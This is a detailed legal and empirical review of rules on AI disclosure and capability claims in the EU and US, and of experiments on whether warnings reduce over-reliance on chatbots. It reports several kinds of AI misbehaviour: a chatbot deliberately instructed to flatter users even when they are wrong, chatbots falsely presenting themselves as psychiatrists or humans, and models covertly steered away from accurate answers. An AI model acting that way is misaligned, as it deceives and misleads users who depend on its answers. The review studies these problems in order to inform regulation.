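Participants in many of the experiments described earlier, including Dreyfuss and Raux's maths study and the Oxford trial, already knew they were dealing with AI, so an Article 50 notice would have given them no new information.

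The same problem arises among experts with the diagnostic system that the Commission exempts. Research on automation bias in pathologists suggests that doctors may know a suggestion comes from AI and still accept it when it is wrong. The exemption makes sense if the purpose of notice is to tell users that the system is AI, but much less if it is to prevent over-reliance. Article 14 may help if the system counts as high-risk, but not before December 2027.

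The Commission's list of conversations likely to need reminders includes health, legal and financial advice, where misplaced trust can do serious harm. The guidelines could have recommended that these reminders mention known weaknesses, for example that a chatbot often misses symptoms the user has not described. Without this information, a person seeking medical advice may be reminded several times that the adviser is AI and still not know when to see a doctor.

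The narrower duty has a practical defence. Almost any company can truthfully state that its chatbot is AI, and an authority can check within minutes whether it has. A statement of accuracy would be much harder to write and check, because a chatbot has so many uses and changes so often. A rule that covers thousands of products probably has to begin with information that every provider has. That explains why the notice contains so little, but it is still no substitute for information about capability.

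### Whether consumer law fills the gap

The AI Act leaves EU consumer law in force. Directive 2005/29/EC, on unfair commercial practices, bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, including its benefits, risks and expected results. A claim can mislead through its overall presentation even if every fact in it is correct. The directive also bans leaving out important information that the average consumer needs to make an informed purchasing decision. The European Commission points out that duties to inform consumers apply even where the use of AI is obvious.

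Consumer law can therefore address capability in a way that Article 50 does not. If a company advertised that its chatbot answered 99% of tax questions correctly when the true figure was 80%, it would probably break the directive even if it clearly disclosed that the chatbot was AI. The directive can also apply to omissions. In June 2025 Italy's consumer and competition authority, the AGCM, began investigating whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could make up false information. The AGCM closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek committed to making its warnings clearer.

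The Italian case concerned whether users knew that the chatbot could be wrong, which bears more closely on perceived capability than whether they knew it was AI. But a general warning doesn't tell users which answers to check. An authority that wanted to require more detail would have to decide which of a chatbot's many success rates consumers need to know.

The directive is also a poor fit for mistakes that users make on their own. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants judged ChatGPT by what people find difficult, though no advertisement told them to. If a company makes no exaggerated claim, a regulator would have to argue that the company left out something important. The directive protects consumers in their dealings with traders, so it does not directly help an employee who overrates a tool their employer bought.

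Both the directive and Article 50(1) use the standard of an average person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The directive's preamble says courts must use their own judgement, not a statistical test, to decide how a typical consumer would react. In *Gut Springenheide*, a 1998 case about claims on egg boxes, the Court of Justice said national courts could commission a consumer survey or an expert report if they found this particularly difficult, but did not require them to.

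The standard can leave a large minority unprotected. Suppose 15% of buyers misunderstand a claim about a chatbot and act on it. A court could still decide that the average consumer would have understood the claim, even though the same result would miss the FDA's usual 90% target for the most serious drug warnings. The directive gives extra protection to groups who are especially vulnerable, for instance because of their age, if the company could foresee the effect on them, but people who overrate chatbots do not necessarily belong to such a group.

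People also project their own preferences onto a chatbot, as He and colleagues found, so a court might find no single answer to what the average consumer expects of it. However, the law has become somewhat more realistic about how people think. In its 2024 *Compass Banca* judgment, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even the average consumer's decisions.

New rules on defective products add another route to compensation. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider how safe people are entitled to expect it to be, given how the company presents it and how people can be expected to use it. Exaggerated marketing could therefore strengthen an injured user's case. But the directive covers harm such as injury, damaged property and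 lost data, not purely financial losses. Someone who loses their savings by following a chatbot's investment advice would have to sue under other laws.

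## United States law on AI capability claims and chatbot notices

In the United States, as in Europe, a company that exaggerates what its AI can do may break consumer protection law. The FTC also requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, a rule it set out in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment. A seller that advertises its software as 95% accurate based on a guess breaks this rule even if a later test confirms the figure.

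Companies must therefore measure actual capability before they advertise it, but a company that advertises no particular capability doesn't have to measure anything, no matter how much its customers overrate the product.

### DoNotPay and Workado

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", an online service that wrote legal demand letters and started cases in small claims courts. In September 2024, the FTC announced a complaint charging that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its work. Under the substantiation rule, the agency did not need to show how many of the letters contained mistakes.

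The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on January 14, 2025, settled the case without an admission from DoNotPay. The company had to pay $193,000, and it may no longer claim or imply that its service works like a human lawyer unless it already has reliable evidence. The evidence must come from tests or other research that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The same condition applies to any other professional service the company offers online, such as accounting, translation or medical advice. DoNotPay must also keep test results and complaints that cast doubt on its claims.

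The order gave DoNotPay 180 days to email people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. In the prescribed email, the company explains that, according to the FTC, it lacked proof that its service worked like a human lawyer, and that it has stopped claiming this. The email does not mention how often the documents were wrong or suggest that customers ask a lawyer to check them. A customer who joined in January 2021 might not have received this notice until July 2025.

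Workado advertised its AI Content Detector, which judges whether a person or a machine wrote a text, as 98% accurate. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* reports that, according to the FTC's complaint against the company, independent testing found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose writing. Workado said it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the company had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing effectively.

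Suppose an editor runs 100 blog posts through such a detector, 20 of them written by AI, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds of post. At the advertised 98% accuracy, it flags about 21 posts as AI-written, and 92% of those flags are correct. At 53% accuracy, it flags about 48, and only 22% are correct, so an editor who believed the advertisement could wrongly accuse about 38 human writers.

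The FTC's final order, from August 2025, prohibits Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. The company also had to email customers about the settlement. The version that the FTC (2025) proposed in April applied this requirement to everyone who had subscribed to the company's detection products.

Both groups of customers therefore learned of the cases only after they had paid for the products and perhaps acted on the results. DoNotPay had to report how many customers it had identified, but not whether they understood the email or changed their minds about the service.

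### The FTC's proposal on hidden objectives

Both cases began with particular claims about performance. In July 2026 the FTC proposed inferring a much broader claim from the way companies market AI. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers by steering a system away from what they "requested or would otherwise expect", even if the company does so to comply with state law.

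The FTC (2026) proposed its policy statement in response to an executive order from President Trump, which asked it to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models." Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains the agency's reasoning. The FTC argues that companies that market AI as a tool for solving problems imply that it will produce the best answer the technology allows, and that consumers come to expect this. In the agency's view, a company misleads consumers if it secretly trains a model to distort factual answers, for example to correct what its developers consider historical injustices.

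The FTC accepts that people want more than accuracy. IAPP's *A view from DC* quotes a passage saying that users might expect a chatbot to "balance succinctness, clarity, relevance, accuracy and other objectives", and that some requests, such as those for entertainment, may call for inaccurate output.

The proposal treats a model's unintended errors differently from deliberate steering. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that hallucinations, the false statements a model produces because of its technical limits, do not "in and of themselves" raise a legal issue under the proposal. A company could still deceive people by misrepresenting how likely hallucinations are. But the proposal offers little help to users who assume that errors are rare when the company has said nothing about them.

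That omission matters because most of the misperception measured in experiments involves honest errors, such as ChatGPT's mistakes on easy maths problems.

Companies could avoid liability under the proposal by disclosing their other objectives. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough, and the further a product departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure would need to be. But Steptoe notes that the proposal gives relatively little guidance on what disclosure would be adequate.

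In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) objects that the FTC has presumed what consumers expect without measuring it. The FTC's own 1983 policy on deception requires outside evidence, such as a consumer survey, when an implied claim is not reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. Sayyed thinks many of the slogans the FTC relies on, including "Like an expert in your pocket", are exaggerations that reasonable people do not take literally.

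The FTC's main evidence is a figure from a Forbes column, which says that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI output without checking it. As Sayyed points out, this may show that people rely on AI, but not what they think its developers trained it to do. It also doesn't clearly show over-reliance, since many requests have little at stake.

The FTC could collect better evidence by using its power to demand information from companies, as Sayyed suggests. In 2025 it used this power to order seven chatbot companies to report on matters including safety. A survey would have to ask about particular products and tasks, because people may expect different things from a homework helper than from a companion.

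Sayyed also considers the proposal selective. Its examples of wrongful steering concern aims such as equity, while it exempts some refusals and limits for cybersecurity. When an undisclosed safety rule blocks a request, the user also fails to get what they asked for. The objection is strongest as a point about evidence. Users may well expect a chatbot to refuse some dangerous requests, but the FTC would need to establish that too.

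The proposal is nonbinding, and a final version would only describe how the FTC intends to apply existing law. Its argument that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, with Colorado's AI Act as the main example, is also weaker than it may seem. A company could satisfy both governments by following Colorado's law and disclosing that it had adjusted its system to do so.

### When a chatbot claims to be a professional

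A company can advertise modestly and still offer a chatbot that tells users it is a psychiatrist. Pennsylvania took action in 2026 over a chatbot that presented itself as one. Such false claims appear in private conversations, which neither the regulator nor the company's marketing department is likely to see.

California prohibits people from using titles and phrases that falsely imply they hold a health care licence. AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends that prohibition to companies that develop or deploy AI. Their advertising and their systems' conversations with users may not imply that a licensed person is providing the care or advice. The state boards that license health professionals can enforce the law, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation.

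Other states have adopted similar rules. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts at least eight state laws that deal solely with mental health chatbots and restrict such claims. Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed the first three. Colorado's companion-chatbot law also restricts claims to be a dietitian or an attorney.

These rules are easier to enforce than a rule about accuracy. No chatbot has a medical licence, so an investigator with a record of the conversation can show that a chatbot's claim to be a doctor is false without testing its medical advice. But a chatbot can give the same advice just as confidently without calling itself a doctor. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make answers more convincing, which suggests that users would still place some unwarranted trust in the chatbot without the title.

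### Notices on companion chatbots

Lawmakers in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By September 1, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii had taken effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

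California's SB 243 requires companies to give clear notice that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. A user the company knows is 15 who chats from 4 p.m. to 11 p.m. should therefore see reminders by 7 p.m. and 10 p.m. An adult might see no notice if it was obvious that the chatbot was AI.

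SB 243 also requires companies to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This disclosure is closer to a warning about the product itself, but it does not help parents work out which minors should avoid the chatbots or why. A person injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

New York requires a company to state that the user is not communicating with a human, regardless of the user's age or whether anyone would be misled. The company must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though the opening notice is not required more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The table shows some other differences, mostly from the comparison by Tobey and colleagues.

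| State | What differs |
|---|---|
| Washington | Companies must prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states require this only for minors |
| Colorado and Georgia | Companies must use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages. Georgia limits this duty according to the risk of sexually explicit content |
| Connecticut | Companies may not offer minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions |
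| New York and Rhode Island | The companion-chatbot laws had no additional protections for minors as of September 2026 |
| Hawaii | The law has no exception for chatbots with a business purpose |

All twelve laws also require companies to detect when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm and refer them to help. This can protect even users who know they are using a machine.

Whether these laws cover general-purpose assistants depends on how each state defines a companion. Most include only chatbots with human-like features that can sustain a relationship over several interactions. A general assistant that remembers its user and chats about their problems might fit that description, even if its maker advertises it for writing and research. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader language about simulating human conversation, so their laws are much more likely to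 cover an assistant unless an exception applies.

On October 28, 2026, New York's governor signed S9051B, which restricts the features that companies may offer to minors rather than requiring another notice. Such a restriction can protect a child who ignores every reminder, or who understands that a companion is software and becomes dependent on it anyway. Its effect on general-purpose assistants also depends on definitions. A law that covers only companions gives a company a reason to argue that its product is something else, such as a homework assistant, but that argument would not help if the law restricted the feature in every product.

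### The beliefs that no rule corrects

The American rules differ in whose conduct they treat as the source of a mistaken belief.

| Source of the belief | Rules that address it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim by the maker | FTC substantiation, AB 489's limits on advertising, and the California DMV's case against Tesla | Products whose makers claim little |
| A false claim by the chatbot | AB 489 and Colorado's limits on professional claims, and Washington's ban on claiming to be human | Answers that are wrong but involve no false identity or licence |
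| The user's own inference | Notices that a chatbot is AI | How well the chatbot performs a given task |

US law gives the least attention to what users infer on their own. Suppose a student watches a chatbot solve a difficult calculus problem, then trusts it to count the cells in a photograph from a biology class, and it gets the count wrong. The company could still have complied with every rule in the table, since it never advertised the chatbot for counting, the chatbot never claimed to be a biologist, and the student always knew it was AI.

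The FTC might be able to use its separate authority over unfair practices. Federal law treats a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. International Harvester made tractors that could spray burning fuel when someone opened the fuel cap. In 1984, the FTC found the company's failure to warn farmers unfair but not deceptive. The FTC could make a similar argument against a company that knew users were getting hurt by relying on its chatbot for a particular task and did not warn them.

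The comparison is closest when the danger is specific and the company knows about it, and weaker for the general tendency to overrate AI. A company could reply that users can avoid injury by checking the answers, and that the chatbot's benefits outweigh the occasional mistake. The FTC would then need evidence about what users believed, whether they could have spotted the errors, and how often the errors hurt them.

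### What the government can make a company say

The First Amendment limits laws that compel companies to speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld an Ohio advertising rule as applied to a lawyer who had told potential clients that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court allowed the state to require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their own services if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

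In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against two notices that California required from pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell patients about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned services the clinics did not provide and abortion was a controversial subject. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they were unlicensed. Although this notice stated a plain fact, the Court found it unjustified and too burdensome, partly because centres might have to print it in as many as 13 languages.

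Sayyed applies this limit to the FTC's proposal. The agency could probably require an accurate, factual description of a system's objectives and limitations, but would run into difficulty if it made a company say that its product puts ideology ahead of accuracy. The company would then have to take the government's side in an argument about the product's design.

A warning about capability could fall anywhere between these extremes. The wordings below are invented, and the legal assessments are informed guesses.

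| Warning | How easy it would be to require | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| "You are talking to AI, not a person." | Easiest, because it is a simple fact | Nothing about accuracy |
| "This chatbot can give wrong answers." | Fairly easy, because it is true of every current chatbot | That some answers need checking, but not which |
| "In a state test, this chatbot gave correct advice on when to see a doctor 60% of the time." | Harder, because the company may dispute the test | How far to trust it for one task |
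| "This chatbot is unsafe for medical advice." | Hardest, because it is a disputed judgement | To stay away, even where it might help |

The test result would be the most informative of these, and it could qualify as factual if the test was sound and the notice described it precisely. The dispute would be over details such as who wrote the questions, which version of the model was tested and whether real patients ask similar questions. An outdated result would be especially open to legal challenge, since it may no longer be true of the current model. A state that required a separate figure for every common task could exceed the limit on burdensome notices.

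The two Supreme Court cases also suggest when a government needs to measure what people believe. In *Zauderer*, the Court thought it self-evident that ordinary people would not distinguish legal "fees" from "costs", so Ohio did not need a survey. In *NIFLA*, California had no evidence that women were unaware that the unlicensed centres lacked licensed medical staff, and this counted against the notice. Misperception of a chatbot's abilities is seldom self-evident, because people overrate it on some tasks and underrate it on others. A state requiring a warning about one of those tasks would have a much better defence if it had first surveyed users and found that they misjudged how well the chatbot performed it.

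## Experiments on whether warnings and disclosures change beliefs and behaviour

A survey can show that users misjudge a chatbot, but not whether a warning would correct them. To test that, researchers randomly assign people to see different notices, or none, and compare what they then believe and do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews such experiments and distinguishes reliance from two steps that may come before it, scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it). A person may doubt an answer and still follow it, or check it and miss the mistake. Nearly all the studies measure reliance but few measure scepticism, so they can show that a notice failed without showing why.

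### Notices that a chatbot is AI or may flatter its user

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter users even when the users are wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning banner could protect people from it in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data, and analysed results from 2,610 people.

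Each participant had been in a dispute with someone, for example over leaving a person out, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was GPT-4o with instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable." About a quarter of the participants saw no banner. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation:

- The AI notice said "This chatbot is AI, not human."
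- The flattery warning said that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The longer warning added that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The table shows how each group differed from the group with no banner. The unit, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

| What participants rated | AI notice | Flattery warning | Longer warning |
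|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No detectable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Their likelihood of using it again | No detectable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Whether they had been in the right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
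| Their willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Even the largest of these effects, a *d* of −0.18, is small. If people who saw the warning banner were paired at random with people who did not, the person who had not seen it would trust the chatbot more in about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% if the banner had no effect.

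The researchers designed the experiment to detect effects of 0.15 or more. They decided in advance to conclude that a banner had no meaningful effect on people's judgement of their dispute only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out an improvement of that size. The AI notice and the longer warning met this standard for willingness to repair the conflict. Neither flattery warning met it for whether people thought they had been in the right, because the intervals allowed for improvements of 0.19 and 0.20.

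The contrast in the paper's title is therefore less certain than it sounds. The warning banners reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by a similar 0.08 or 0.09, but only the first reduction was statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that the banners did not greatly change how people judged their own behaviour, but a small benefit is still possible.

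Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why a warning might change people's opinions of a chatbot more than it changes the chatbot's influence on them. People may use the warning when they stop to evaluate the chatbot, while flattery works through the feeling of being understood, which none of the banners reduced. They may accept that chatbots flatter other people but doubt that chatbots are flattering them. Or the warning may give them a false sense that they understand the system, which can make them rely on it more. The experiment did not test these explanations against each other.

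Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment could not measure how much the flattery itself had influenced them. For that, the researchers rely on earlier work, including *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Human Progress quotes the abstract of another experiment, with less worrying results, in which 1,500 people made decisions with advice from a measurably sycophantic model. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings. Sycophancy may matter more in personal disputes than in the economic and social decisions this experiment covered, or when a model has explicit instructions to take the user's side.

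The plain AI notice probably had no effect because participants already knew they were talking to AI. A similar label can change beliefs when the source is less obvious. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), researchers showed an article to a probability sample of British adults and labelled it as AI-generated for half of them. The label made the article seem less accurate, though it had limited wider effects. Both groups read the same text, so the label lowered people's trust even though it gave them no information about whether this particular article was right.

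### Companion framing and the case against reminders

Companies and the media also influence what people think a chatbot is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, as tools or as companions, or to watch no video. Participants then rated how much they thought the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

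People who watched the companion video rated how far chatbots have mind-like capacities at an average of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference came from cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), not physical ones such as tiredness. But the companion video did not make people trust what the models said, so believing that a chatbot has something like a mind is evidently different from believing that its answers are correct. Its viewers rated their trust at 4.31, compared with 4.77 for people who had watched the tool video.

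A second preregistered experiment, with 604 people, tested whether the videos affected how much people relied on a chatbot's answers. Participants answered eight factual questions after reading answers from a fictional system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and this hardly varied with the video they had watched. Those who had seen the machine video agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all participants. The machine video may have made people more alert to visible problems. The companion video changed people's beliefs about the chatbot but not their overall reliance on its answers.

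Laws that require companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human aim instead to prevent emotional dependence. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that the reminders may fail or even do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they point to several studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots they knew were not human.

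They also think that knowing a chatbot is a machine can strengthen people's attachment to it. People may confide in a chatbot because a machine will not judge them or tell their classmates, and confiding in someone usually makes people feel closer to them. Reminding people that they are talking to a machine could therefore encourage the dependence it is meant to prevent.

Their other concern is distress, because some users are comforted by a chatbot and saddened that it is not a person. Campos-Castillo said in an interview (Higley, 2026, *Ask the expert*) that reminding isolated people that their one companion is artificial might increase the risk of suicide. New York's required notice says that the companion is not human and also that it "is unable to feel human emotion."

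This argument is plausible, but the researchers have not shown that reminders cause these harms. There is evidence that attached users already know what they are talking to, which suggests that many reminders are unnecessary. The evidence linking reminders to suicide is much weaker, since it rests on a few cases where other causes may have mattered more. It is still a reason to test reminders carefully, because a rare harm could matter a lot in a product with millions of users.

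UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of British Columbia favour reminders within the chat, partly because some users do not know that chatbots are not real. A reminder could help these users but upset someone who already knows what a chatbot is. Laestadius therefore wants research on when chatbots should give reminders and when they should pause them. A rule that requires one every three hours applies regardless of what the user is talking about.

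### Information about how accurate a system is

Some disclosures give users information they don't already have. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested what people do with accuracy scores in a simulated market. The market contained AI "lemons", the economists' term for bad products that buyers cannot tell from good ones before they buy.

The 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or give it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers. Good systems were right 90% of the time. The researchers set the average accuracy of the bad systems, called lemons, at 15%, and expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. New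 systems appeared after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

One group saw only the systems' names. Another saw an accuracy score for each system. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons, much as a product can do well on a standard test and badly in use. A third group also saw the quality of each system's data, which let them identify every lemon.

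The next table shows how often people chose a lemon when they gave a decision to AI. The last column shows the calculated rate if they had picked at random among the systems with high scores.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Names only | Accuracy scores | Random choice among high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

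Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used the scores less effectively as lemons became more common. The last column suggests that much of the decline came from the scores becoming less reliable. When there were six lemons, six systems had high scores and two of those were lemons, so even someone who used the scores perfectly would choose a lemon a third of the time, which is almost exactly how often participants did. When there were nine lemons, participants did worse than someone using the scores perfectly.

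The scores led to about 1.2 more correct answers per ten decisions when there were three lemons and 0.8 more when there were six, but did not clearly improve results when there were nine. They changed which system people chose but did not significantly change how often people used AI. In the markets with nine lemons, people who saw only names and people who saw accuracy scores both still gave AI about a third of their decisions, even though a system with a high score would have been right only about 34% of the time on average.

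The researchers tested full disclosure only in the market with nine lemons. Participants who saw it chose the one good system for about 92% of the decisions they gave to AI, and got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw only names. Yet they gave AI only 57.7% of their decisions, and deciding the rest themselves lost them the equivalent of about five correct answers out of 30. The group had only 30 people, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but they relied on AI substantially less than they should have.

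Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have overestimated their own ability or wanted to stay in control. If overconfidence was the cause, full disclosure could correct people's beliefs about the AI and still leave them mistaken about whether they need its help. A person who knows a system is 90% accurate will still decline to use it if they wrongly believe they are 95% accurate themselves.

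The experiment supports publishing even an incomplete accuracy score when people are choosing between systems for the same task. People who saw scores in the market with six lemons did about as well as people who saw only names in the market with three. A regulator could not copy the design directly for a chatbot, because a chatbot would need a separate score for each of its many tasks. In their 2025 paper on over-reliance, Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that a figure such as 85% on MMLU, a common test of knowledge across many subjects, means much to an ordinary user. They recommend simpler summaries of how a system is likely to perform.

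People may also respond differently to the same level of confidence depending on the system's answer. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw an AI's verdict on whether something was truthful or deceptive. When the AI was very confident of deception, participants' own ratings differed from its rating by an average of 26 points if its accuracy was high and 40 if it was low. When it was very confident of truthfulness, the differences were 15 and 23 points. People followed the more accurate system more closely but were still reluctant to accept an accusation. A confidence figure may therefore work less well for some kinds of answer than for others.

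### General warnings and lessons about AI

Many chatbots display a general notice that they can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the wording "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three deliberately ambiguous cases. Each student then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed 15.3% of their diagnoses without the warning and 15.9% with it.

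This trial is weaker evidence against warnings than its title suggests. The confidence interval is wide enough that the warning could have roughly halved the odds of a student changing a diagnosis, or more than doubled them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier studies, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. Since both diagnoses were reasonable, a student who changed their mind had not necessarily relied on ChatGPT too much. The trial mainly shows that the notice had no dramatic effect on people who were already sceptical.

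In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic questions and numerical estimates, which have clearly right and wrong answers. Some people saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got advice that left them to work out the final answer. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each method reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but the methods generally did not help people use the advice more appropriately. Some participants became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to follow it.

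If a chatbot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and a warning makes people reject a tenth of each, they avoid one wrong answer but lose nine right ones. Assuming that rejecting an answer has no other effect, they benefit only if a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. The warning might be worthwhile for answers about medicine doses but not for recipe ideas.

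Short lessons can have the same drawback. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some Estonian high-school students a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, and gave the others only a brief introduction. All the students then solved eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

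In Puppart and Aru's experiment, a written lesson about ChatGPT did not significantly reduce students' acceptance of wrong suggestions, which was 49% with the lesson and 56% without it. But students who read the lesson ignored 37% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19% among those who did not. They also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, though not about its limitations. Only 36 students took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful reduction in over-reliance. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce it.

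Other teaching has had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), AI literacy teaching helped students better manage their use of a language model in a science task.

AI errors can mislead even trained users. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. The researchers randomly assigned them access to ChatGPT suggestions that either contained deliberate, clinically significant errors or were error-free. Physicians given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial shows that regulators should not treat a training certificate as proof that a doctor will catch an AI's mistakes. It had no untrained group, so the effect of the course is unknown.

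### Doubt about a particular answer

A chatbot can also express doubt about one answer and confidence in the next. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which users were less likely to accept wrong answers that included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording. Steyvers and colleagues found that matching a model's language to its internal confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

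Showing users the probability an AI assigns to its prediction may also help them catch its errors, though the evidence is weaker. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles with an AI that was sometimes wrong. They recovered from 37.5% of its errors when they saw the probability, compared with 16.2% when they saw a written explanation. However, they also agreed with correct predictions less often when they saw the probability (75.8% versus 84.2%). The differences across the study's conditions were not statistically significant.

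Blanchard and colleagues describe a large preregistered experiment by Sunnie Kim and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept a chatbot's answers, both right and wrong. Links to sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers, perhaps because they made checking easier. Requiring chatbots to explain their answers could therefore increase over-reliance, while requiring them to cite sources might reduce it.

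But people who check a chatbot's answer do not always find the error. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot. Many still relied on the chatbot's answer because they had seen it first and looked for confirmation of it. Participants who had the most trust in chatbots sometimes used the chatbot to check its own answers. "Check important info" is good advice, but a company that measures checking by counting clicks on its sources would overestimate how much checking protects people.

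Telling people where a system tends to fail may help more. Blanchard and colleagues report that in a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, descriptions of an AI's typical errors helped people detect mistakes and rely on the AI more appropriately in three tasks. Users of a general-purpose chatbot need something similar, such as a notice that the chatbot often miscounts objects in pictures. The developer would first have to find the weakness, and the notice would have to change when a new model no longer had it.

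### What distinguishes the disclosures that change behaviour

The effects differ according to whether the information helps people make a particular choice.

| What users learn | Effect on beliefs | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot is AI, when they already know it | None detected | None detected |
| A chatbot may flatter them | Slightly less trust | No reliable change in what they intend to do |
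| Language models are like companions | More mental capacities attributed to them | No overall change in reliance on factual answers |
| A chatbot can make mistakes | Seldom measured | Weak and mixed, sometimes with less use of good advice |
| How accurate competing systems are | Not clearly measured | Better choice of system, but no more or less use of AI |
| How certain a chatbot is of one answer | Confidence closer to the truth | Often fewer wrong answers accepted, depending on the wording |
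| Where a system tends to fail | Seldom measured separately | Better detection of errors in three tasks |

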